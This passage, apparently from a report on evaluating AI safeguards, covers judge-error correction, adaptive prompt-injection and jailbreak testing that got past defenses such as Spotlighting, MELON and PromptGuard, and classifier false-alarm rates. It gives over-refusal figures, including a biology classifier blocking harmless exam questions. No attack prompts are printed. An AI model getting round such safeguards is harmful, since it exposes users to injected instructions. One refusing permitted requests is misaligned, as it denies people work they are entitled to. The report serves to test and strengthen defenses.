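The judge counts 2.3% of failures as successes (f = 0.023) and misses 23.6% of real successes (t = 1 − 0.236 = 0.764), so the corrected rate is (observed rate − 0.023) / 0.741. An observed rate of 5% becomes 3.6%, and 50% becomes 64%. Wrongly counted failures inflate the total at low rates, where there are few real successes to miss, but missed successes outweigh them at high rates. An observed rate below 2.3% gives a negative result, which means only that the judge's errors could account for every success it counted.

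When the observed rate is low, small errors in f can greatly change the estimated true rate. FAR.AI's 95% confidence interval for f runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so an observed 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from 5.2% (if f is 1.1%) to 0.8% (if f is 4.4%).

The way FAR.AI chose its 600 attempts is a bigger problem for the correction. For 400 attempts on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, as scored by the judge. This is a sensible way to find both kinds of error, but it makes the pooled error rates depend on the mix. Of the 206 attempts in this group that the judge had scored as failures, people found that 58 (28%) were real successes. If the judge had scored only 5% of all attempts on these two models as successes, and 28% of the remaining 95% were real successes too, the true rate would be about 32%, not the 3.6% given by the formula.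 At an observed rate of 50%, close to the mix in the sample, the same calculation gives 63%, almost the same as the formula.

The other 200 attempts were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which have stronger safeguards. The judge counted two successes, and people found none. Because the sample contained no real successes, it can't show how many the judge would miss on a well-defended model. The 23.6% comes entirely from Grok and Gemini, so using it to correct a low success rate on a strong defense is guesswork.

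The labels also have a weakness, because reviewers relabeled only the attempts on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. They relabeled these 84 of the 600 attempts before the final figures, without seeing the judge's verdict or the first label. That lowered f from 2.9% to 2.3% and the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6%. A second labeler read 120 of the 600 attempts, but the team used those labels only to measure how often people agreed, so any mistakes that the judge and the first labeler shared are still in the figures.

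The correction applies to single attempts, not to goals tried many times. If a judge wrongly scores 2.3% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, about 90% of goals will have at least one reported success in 100 tries, even if no attack ever works. Testers who allow many tries should have people check the answers that decide whether a goal counts as achieved.

Using one set of error rates for two systems can also make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the corrected comparison is biased when the judge's error rates differ between the systems, and that the bias grows as t − f shrinks. In a test on biology exam questions, the shared correction produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each system. For a defense, this means measuring them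 both with and without the defense.

### Scoring both tools the same way

Testers should decide what counts as a successful attack before they see any results. FAR.AI's criteria require an answer to be specific enough to act on and relevant to the attacker's goal. A harmful answer counts as a success even if it opens with a refusal, but "Sure, here's how" followed by nothing useful doesn't count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a looser standard that counts partial compliance with heavy caveats as a success. Either standard can be reasonable, but a developer who chooses after seeing the scores can pick the one that favors its tool.

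People should then label samples of answers from both the defended and the undefended model, without knowing which model produced each answer or the automated judge's verdict. Two people should label at least some of the answers to show how often labelers disagree. Testers can sample by the judge's verdict, as FAR.AI did, if they scale the results back up to the full test. Here is an invented example with 400 attempts on each model.

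| | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|
| Successes counted by the judge | 200 (50%) | 20 (5%) |
| Real successes among those that people labeled | 95 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Real successes among labeled "failures" | 25 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Estimated real successes | 190 + 50 = 240 (60%) | 15 + 11 = 26 (7%) |

This method doesn't use error rates from other models, but it needs enough labels, especially for the judge's "failures" on the defended model. With 3 real successes among 100 labeled "failures", the defended model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%. Labeling more of the 380 "failures" would narrow that range.

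The developer should publish the judge's version, instructions and threshold, along with its error rates for each model. If the attack used a judge to choose its next attempt, a different judge should do the final scoring, because the attack may have come to exploit the first judge's mistakes.

Testers should run the new tool and its rival on the same goals with the same number of tries, and score both with the same judge. Copying the rival's rate from an older paper isn't enough, because that paper probably used a different judge. If the older answers are still available, re-scoring them takes little work. Otherwise, the testers have to run the rival again.

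## Testing against attackers who adapt

Careful scoring shows how a defense did against the attacks in the test, but in real use, attackers choose each next attack because it might work. Suppose a collection holds 100 known attacks, and a defense always stops 98 of them and never stops the other two. Its attack success rate on the collection is 2%, which is the right figure only for attackers who try one attack at random and then give up. An attacker who works through the collection in random order gets in after about 34 tries on average (101/3), and one who already knows which two attacks work gets in on the first try.

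Known attacks also may not work on the model under test, because they succeeded against an earlier one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed each attack three times against every model. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. A static test built from attacks on one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is. The Auto Mode test had some of this weakness, since its attacks were optimized against an older Claude model.

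### Earlier failures with image classifiers

Researchers have already faced this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, so researchers proposed many defenses. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that most of the defenses they examined had scored well only because they interfered with the standard test attacks, and modified attacks got past them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 more, although the developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks. Under the evaluation rules that came out of this work, testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, let the attacker query it freely, and fit the attack to the defense. The strictest rule is that testers shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) quote and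 dispute that rule in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Publication still doesn't guarantee that a defense was tested by these rules. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) described a defense, accepted by a top conference, that failed after a change to one line of code, and the developers' fixes failed just as easily.

### The re-test of 12 language-model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied the same rules to 12 defenses for language models. Nasr and colleagues later presented the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. The 12 defenses work in four ways:

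- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markings to the text the model reads.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

The researchers followed each original paper's evaluation, added some benchmarks, and changed the attacker. For each defense, they chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to succeed, gave it feedback and plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. They tested most prompt injection defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. They warn that the rates they report aren't always comparable between defenses, because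 the original evaluations differed.

MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker reached 96%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate was as low as 1% with the fixed attacks and above 95% with the adaptive attacker. Data Sentinel's original paper reported that the defense missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacker got past it every time. The adaptive attacker's success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, though the paper on the adaptive attacks doesn't list an original figure for each of these.

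The fairest before-and-after figures come from runs in which Nasr and colleagues used both kinds of attack themselves. The next table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where MetaSecAlign is itself a retrained Llama model. The automated attacker had up to 800 tries on each of 80 cases. The last column counts only the cases in which the attacker succeeded.

| Defense | Static test | Adaptive test | Median tries to first success |
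|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to this attacker. PIGuard held up best, cutting the rate to 71% and more than tripling the median number of tries, though the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense. MELON held the attacker to 76% in one experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, but the rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design. (The 89% in the table probably also comes from an informed attacker, since the matching figure for Llama is 95%.)

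A static test can also fail to measure a defense at all. AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a useless defense would have scored perfectly. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting, which did nothing for Gemini, may therefore have helped GPT-5 Mini. But this evidence is weak, because the attacker ran only one search per case, results varied a lot between runs, and the success rate with Protect AI's detector was 81%, higher than with no defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

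The 12 defenses don't include designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material. The researchers left these out because planted instructions can't change such a plan, so most of the attacks would have failed automatically. These designs suit fewer tasks. The results are strong evidence that static tests aren't enough reason to trust filters, added instructions or training, but they provide little evidence about systems that limit what an agent can do.

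### People against programs

The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favors the people because the search had one run per scenario, while the people had up to several hundred separate attempts. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A crowd of people is clearly a stronger test than one run of the search, but the evidence doesn't show that a typical skilled person is a stronger test too.

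The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. In one MELON scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it. Even 0.4% is about one success in 250 submissions, and a crowd can easily make that many. But in a scenario with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. The competition gave more points for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations, which could raise the rate. Whether any attack succeeded, and how much work it took, is a better measure here than the success rate per submission.

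### Two studies with lower rates

Some of the same defenses seem to do much better in a study from June 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo had a success rate above 50% against PIGuard, MELON or MetaSecAlign. The next table compares the highest rate for each defense on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with the rates from the earlier study.

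| Defense | Nasr and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 52.5% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 89% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 27.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | 25.0% |

Much of the difference arises because attacks on the undefended model succeeded less often in the newer study. There, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate only from 57.5% to 50%, preventing about an eighth of the successes, whereas in the earlier study it prevented more than a quarter. By that measure, PIGuard did worse in the newer study, even though its attack success rate was lower. MELON, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign did do better in the newer study, each preventing roughly half of the successes.

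The attackers also seem to have been weak. He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which at least one of six simple, fixed attacks had already worked on the undefended model. Trying all six would therefore have succeeded in essentially every case, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5%. At least four of the six adaptive attacks used small language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while the attacker in the earlier study used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the adaptive attacks had 80 to 260 tries per case, compared with 800 in the earlier study, but this probably mattered less because the earlier search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

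He and colleagues also propose their own defense, RETA, and report that the most successful attack against it on Qwen3 4B worked in 3 of 40 cases. That is 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%, and a stronger attacker might succeed far more often. The comparison with other defenses is more convincing. On the same cases, the six attacks succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time against RETA and 12.5% against MetaSecAlign, the next best defense.

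The benchmark by Jain and colleagues, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives lower rates still. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing expenses or drafting support replies. If only the first try counts, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. With up to 15 tries, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the tries ran out. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%. A broader rule for what counts as a success would raise the total in the full paper from 108 to 152 out of 945.)

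Gemini 2.5 Pro had an adaptive attack success rate of 16.8% in one study and 100% in another. The limit of 15 tries can't explain most of the gap, because the attacker in the earlier study needed 13 tries or fewer in about half of its cases. The scenarios, the attacker's method and the definition of success also differed, so neither figure is a general adaptive attack success rate for the model.

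### Learning from failure and trying again

In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, repetition alone could explain most of the rise for Gemini, since a 1% chance of success on each of 15 independent tries gives a 14% chance of at least one success. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the attackers were adapting.

A separate experiment compared, in three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the model's replies with attackers who had to start fresh each time. Both groups had 15 tries. The attackers with feedback succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, and those without it never succeeded. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the model had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but even without them the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

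Feedback doesn't always help attackers, though. In tests of monitors for Google's models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that several adaptive steps worked no better than repeating the first step. An attack program described as adaptive may in practice only be retrying, so testers should try both methods and report the stronger attack.

The attack success rate also depends on whether the defended model keeps the earlier conversation after each try. In tests by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 battles when the model kept it and in 31 when the model started fresh. The fresh-start figure is the more relevant one for a product that lets users open a new chat at any time.

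The choice of attacker matters as much. Against the same three defenders, Claude succeeded in 17% of its battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 in 5%. Some of this gap may be due to differences in how often the models refuse to attack. A developer who tests a defense only against a model that often refuses will overestimate how well the defense works.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have been too generous to attackers and too harsh on defenders. One example is a published attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker is assumed to be a doctor or nurse who can inspect the detection model and knows a large part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor sees about 140 patients a week, while 30% of a week's log holds nearly 25,000 entries. Someone with that much access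 could probably bypass the detector altogether. They add that attackers usually have to probe a system first, which can look very unusual, and that tests of an isolated model don't account for a company noticing this.

The objection is stronger against some tests than others. Participants in the competition succeeded without inside access and without knowing whether a defense was present. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, whereas a stranger who hides instructions in an email normally can't see what the recipient's assistant does with them. The stranger might be able to buy the same assistant and practice on it, so assuming that attackers can watch the agent work is reasonable for a widely sold product but much less so for a company's private system.

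Filters can also be worth having even if a determined attacker gets past them. Nasr and colleagues say filters are fairly easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks. Suppose 950 casual users copy a jailbreak from the internet and 50 persistent ones write their own. A filter cuts the casual users' success rate from 30% to 2% and leaves the persistent users' rate at 96%. The number of people who succeed falls from 333 to 67, an 80% cut. That is a large gain for a company worried about insults and spam. The cut is nearly irrelevant if the worry is biological weapons, because the 48 persistent users who still succeed matter far more than the casual ones.

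A simple defense may help even against attackers who adapt. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later text that contradicted the original task. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios and made no difference in one where the model had to protect a password. These attackers had only 15 tries, so the paragraph may help less against more persistent ones.

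Making an attack harder is useful even if nothing makes it impossible. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes attacks that are possible from those that are feasible for someone with limited computing power. PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46, which could matter a lot if the operator suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, but very little if the attacker's program can make 46 tries in a few minutes at no risk. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defense isn't truly secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it.

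### Choosing the attacker and the budget

The simulated attacker should have the same access as the attacker in the threat model. For a public chatbot, that means having an account, seeing complete replies and being able to start over. Users of a filter usually learn only whether it blocked them. The automated attacker in the 2025 study also received the filter's confidence score, so its results are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary attack. Testers who aren't sure how much an attacker will see can run the test with and without the extra information.

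Assuming that attackers know the design is safer, because papers, former employees and trial and error can all reveal it. He et al. assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except secret credentials. A developer who relies on secrecy should at least measure what happens when the secrecy fails, as the MELON test did.

Testers can use a weaker attacker if they say so. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses attacks already in public circulation and an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place. A defense that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing is much weaker evidence that a defense works, because a stronger attacker might still break it.

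A fair comparison gives attackers the same access as well as the same number of tries, so Luo and Han let every attacker control only the user's message. Attackers who make the same number of queries can still expend different amounts of effort, since *Risk Under Pressure* notes that the computation behind one step can differ by orders of magnitude. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend separate counts of the calls to the target, the calls used to write attacks and the calls to the judge, including failed calls. Timm and colleagues estimate effort in dollars, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) collects the hours of work that human testers report.

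The testing budget should be larger than the effort expected from the attackers who matter. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and using that measurement in a model of real-world risk. As a simplified example, suppose 200 people a year would like to misuse a model, and 5% of them would keep trying for 40 hours. If expert testers need 40 hours to get through, about 10 people a year might succeed. If the testers had stopped after 8 hours without getting through, the developer would know only that the safeguards last at least that long, and couldn't tell whether those 10 people would succeed.

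### When to stop

Testers should set the stopping rule in advance. A common rule is to end each case at the first successful attack or when the budget runs out. Testers shouldn't end the whole test early because the defense is doing well, or keep changing the attack on one tool but not on the one it's being compared with.

The success rates for different numbers of tries show whether the test stopped too early. If the rate is still rising at the end, as in the benchmark with 15 tries, the final figure is a minimum estimate of how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. A rate that levels off is more reassuring, but it may reflect only the limits of one attack method. The automated search in the 2025 study usually leveled off well before 800 tries, yet people succeeded in every scenario where it failed.

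Running several separate searches with different attackers helps with this problem. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they also used three times as many battles. Testers with less money can try to break the defense by hand for a while, then release the code so others can try, as Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to do.

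Before testing a new defense, evaluators should test the attacker on the undefended model and, if possible, on an older defense that others have already broken. If the attacker struggles there, a low success rate against the new defense is little evidence that the defense works. This control would have raised doubts about the 57.5% figure in the June 2026 study before anyone looked at the defended models.

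### How much a survived test proves

Failing to break a defense can be good evidence that it is strong, though not proof that it is unbreakable. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same test exposes weak defenses.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new defenses are strong and pass every test. If a static test is so easy that 90% of the weak defenses also pass, then 72 weak ones pass along with the 20 strong ones. A defense that passes then has a 22% chance of being strong, barely more than the 20% chance it had before the test. If a skilled adaptive team instead breaks 90% of the weak defenses, only 8 weak ones survive along with the 20 strong ones, and the chance rises to 71%. These percentages are invented, but a reader can ask how many other defenses a real team has tried to break and how many it broke. If the team has never broken one, its failure to break a new defense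 is little evidence that the defense is strong.

Researchers eventually developed standard automated attacks that reliably broke weak defenses for image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that language models are harder to test because the range of possible attacks is enormous, harm is hard to define precisely, and people still have to invent many of the attacks. Even a skilled team can therefore miss a weakness that someone else soon finds.

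A good result also becomes less reliable as attackers share new methods. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a set limit, and includes continued testing after release. It assumes, as an example, that the developer needs a month to respond to a new problem. The tests then have to give at least a month's warning before the risk crosses the limit, so a developer that repeats its adaptive tests once a year could rely for most of the year on a result that no longer holds.

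## Counting false alarms in real traffic

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) therefore argues that a fall in attack success means nothing unless the resulting false alarms are reported with it. On a large service, almost every conversation is harmless, so even a tiny false alarm rate can interrupt many people.

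### One harmful conversation in 100,000

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 harmless ones. The table shows the results for a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones, at two false alarm rates.

| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 95 | 95 |
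| Harmless conversations flagged | 99,999 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 1,054 | 1 in 106 |
| Hours to review every flag, at 3 minutes each | 5,005 | 505 |

The lower rate spares 90,000 people a day, but a reviewer would still read about 105 harmless conversations for each harmful one. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%. In general, if t is the share of harmful items caught, f the false alarm rate and π the share of traffic that is harmful, the share of flags that are real is

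tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

The result depends heavily on π. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, as might be true of insults, about 1 flag in 12 would be real at the 1% rate.

This is hard to see from the usual summary figures. Accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, is 99% for this classifier at the 1% rate and 99.999% for a program that never flags anything. F1, which combines misses and false alarms, changes with the mix of harmful and harmless items. The same classifier has an F1 of 97 out of 100 on a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, but only 0.2 out of 100 on the chatbot's traffic.

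A classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on how much of the traffic is harmful. But AUC also equals the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and no operator would accept most of those rates. A classifier that caught nothing at false alarm rates below 0.1% could still have an AUC of 0.999.

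| False alarm rate | Tool A catches | Tool B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 70% |
| 1% | 75% | 80% |
| 10% | 99% | 88% |

Tool A has the higher AUC if it keeps its lead at false alarm rates above 10%, but Tool B is better at any rate a large service could tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the false alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%. On that scale, average detection is about 72% for Tool A and about 80% for Tool B. They preferred this to comparing detection at one false alarm rate, which they considered too noisy.

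### What a flag costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. Blocking leaves the user without an answer. Falling back to a weaker model gives the user an answer that may be worse. Human review may not affect the user, but it takes a reviewer's time.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company's apps automatically send flagged requests to its latest Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, but they can set up a fallback to another model. If the fallback spoils 1 in 20 of the answers it replaces, 100,000 false alarms would spoil 5,000 answers, whereas refusals would spoil all 100,000.

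Both responses can cause further trouble. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, found that flagged questions produced an error in Claude Code, and warns that one such error can halt a job shared among several AI agents. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded the fallback to Opus in a separate log, so evaluators who didn't search that log could credit Fable 5 with Opus's answers.

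Having people review every flag would take about 626 reviewers at the 1% rate and about 63 at the 0.1% rate, assuming eight-hour shifts and three minutes per flag. Reviewers who see one real case in a thousand may stop reading carefully and dismiss the real one.

A classifier can still be worth using when most of its flags are false. At the 1% rate, it raises about 1,050 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches. That may be acceptable if the harm is help with a biological weapon and each false alarm only makes an answer slightly weaker, but it's far too many if the harm is a rude joke and each false alarm suspends an account.

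### Why a threshold from a balanced test fails

Lowering the threshold of the imaginary classifier in the first section raised its detection rate from 80% to 95% and its false alarm rate from 2% to 15%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, this looked like a slight improvement in accuracy. On the chatbot's traffic, the classifier with the lower threshold catches 15 more harmful conversations and raises 1.3 million more false alarms each day, or about 87,000 for each extra harmful conversation caught.

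The scores can mislead in the same way. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful. But a classifier calibrated on one mix of items is miscalibrated on another. If s is a score from a classifier calibrated on a balanced test, the odds that an item in real traffic is harmful are

s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a conversation is harmful on the balanced test. With 1 harmful conversation in 100,000, it means odds of 99 to 99,999, or a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Correcting for how rare harm is doesn't change which conversations score highest, so the classifier may still be useful, but its threshold has to come from real traffic. Balanced data is common in this field. Cunningham and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts while assuming that harmful ones are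 a negligible share of real traffic.

The formula also assumes that the harmless requests in the test resemble those in real use. The false alarm rate will rise in deployment if the test's harmless requests are easier to classify than real ones, and fall if they are harder. Cunningham and colleagues expected it to fall because many of their harmless test requests looked dangerous.

Guard models can be badly calibrated even before the traffic mix changes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that they tended to be overconfident and were significantly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks. If an overconfident model gives many harmless requests a score close to 1, raising the threshold may do little to separate them from the harmful ones.

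### Refusals of harmless requests

A defense that rarely interferes with ordinary requests may still refuse many harmless ones that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call such refusals over-refusal, and training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can make it worse.

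In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two of the defenses tested, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused under 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, the undefended model refused 12.2%. Self-Reminder raised that rate by 8.3 percentage points, and RPO raised it by 16.1, more than doubling it. RPO is also one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues got past almost every time.

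XSTest is deliberately hard, so these figures don't represent refusal rates in real traffic. If 2% of harmless conversations resembled it, RPO's extra refusals there would add about 0.3 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be about 32,000 extra refusals daily.

A detector's average false alarm rate over several benchmarks can be much lower than its rate on the benchmark most like real traffic. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) averaged under 1.5% false alarms on seven sets of harmless prompts. It flagged no coding or grade-school math prompts, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, depending on the language model it monitored. Alpaca is probably the closest of the seven to chatbot traffic. At 6.1%, the imaginary service would have 610,000 false alarms a day, compared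 with 140,000 at the same detector's average rate of 1.4%.

Some users will keep getting refusals on a harmless prompt even if they ask again. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks 17.5% of the time. About 9% of the prompts were refused on all four tries, compared with the 0.1% expected if every prompt had the same chance of refusal.

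Many of these tests are too small to support a claim about a large service. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) reports that its safety module raised refusals on 250 XSTest prompts from 37 (14.8%) to 41 (16.4%), a change too small to distinguish from chance. The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* flagged none of 100 harmless prompts, but by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 300,000 false alarms a day on the imaginary service.

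### The change to Fable 5's biology classifier

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. The company had prioritized coverage over precision to release the model sooner, and given the classifier a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch.

The outside test with Claude Code shows how this affected harmless questions. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

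| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Math, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to real traffic, because half of the questions came from the first four subjects, where the classifier blocked 72%. If such questions made up 2% of a service's traffic, the classifier would flag about 1.4% of all conversations, but on a service for nursing students it would flag most conversations. The write-up also emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four unblocked questions would fall in virology by chance about 5% of the time.

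In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. With expert advice, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now usually get through. Questions that could serve either research or weapons work, such as those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to a weaker model.

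The post's only claim about misses is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%. The fall in fallbacks doesn't show which, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the total noticeably. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 biology fallbacks a day, 20 of them for people trying to build a weapon. After an 85% cut, about 15,000 would remain whether the new classifier caught all 20 of those people or only 10.

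The 85% drop in fallbacks also differs from the drop in false alarms. If 10,000 of the 100,000 original fallbacks were for dual-use research that Anthropic still intends to block, and does block, then the remaining 15,000 fallbacks include only 5,000 false alarms, down 94% from 90,000. The 85% figure also combines two changes. Anthropic wrote that the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, and that its boundary had moved toward allowing more. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harm, but moving the boundary to allow more usually means missing more harm as well.

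Anthropic's other documents don't seem to include the missing figure. The contents of the June system card include robustness tests for the cybersecurity safeguards but none for the biology classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, says the new model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Like the June card, it has a section on coverage of cybersecurity harms but no equivalent for biology.

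Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covers earlier models, assesses their biology classifiers by the jailbreaks people found. The company wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, although more than 100 hackers a month took part in a program that paid up to $45,000 for a new one. That is useful evidence about skilled attackers, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests the classifiers miss. The next Risk Report, published in August, covers the company's models and actions only up to July 15, three weeks before the update.

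To show both sides of the tradeoff, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and report results like these (the numbers are invented).

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 10 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Dual-use research requests let through | 20 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Everyday biology questions flagged | 7,000 of 10,000 | 800 of 10,000 |

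In this example, false alarms fall by 89% and misses triple. To separate the effect of retraining from that of moving the boundary, the company could also test the new classifier at a threshold where it misses 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests, as the old one did. If it then flags 2,000 everyday questions, retraining removed 5,000 false alarms without adding misses, and moving the boundary removed the other 1,200 but added 20 misses per 1,000 harmful requests. Publishing these totals wouldn't show attackers which requests get through.

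The August figure is good evidence that harmless users are now interrupted less often. It isn't evidence either way on whether the classifier still catches as much harm.

### Setting the limit first

An operator should decide how many false alarms it can accept before looking at any tool's results. A team that can review 2,000 flags a day from 10 million conversations can accept a false alarm rate of about 0.02%. If flags trigger a fallback instead of review, the limit might be much higher.

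The operator then sets each tool's threshold to give that rate on one sample of harmless requests, and compares the tools on items outside that sample. Measuring a low rate requires a large sample. At 0.02%, 100,000 harmless requests produce about 20 false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.012% to 0.031%. Reporting detection at a few nearby false-alarm rates shows whether the ranking depends on the exact limit.

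The best harmless requests for measuring false alarms come from the operator's own users. In shadow mode, a classifier scores real conversations but its flags have no effect. When harm is very rare, the share of conversations it flags almost equals its false alarm rate, so the operator can estimate that rate without labeling anything. Shadow mode doesn't show how people react to a block, such as by rewording the question or leaving, so a small live trial should follow.

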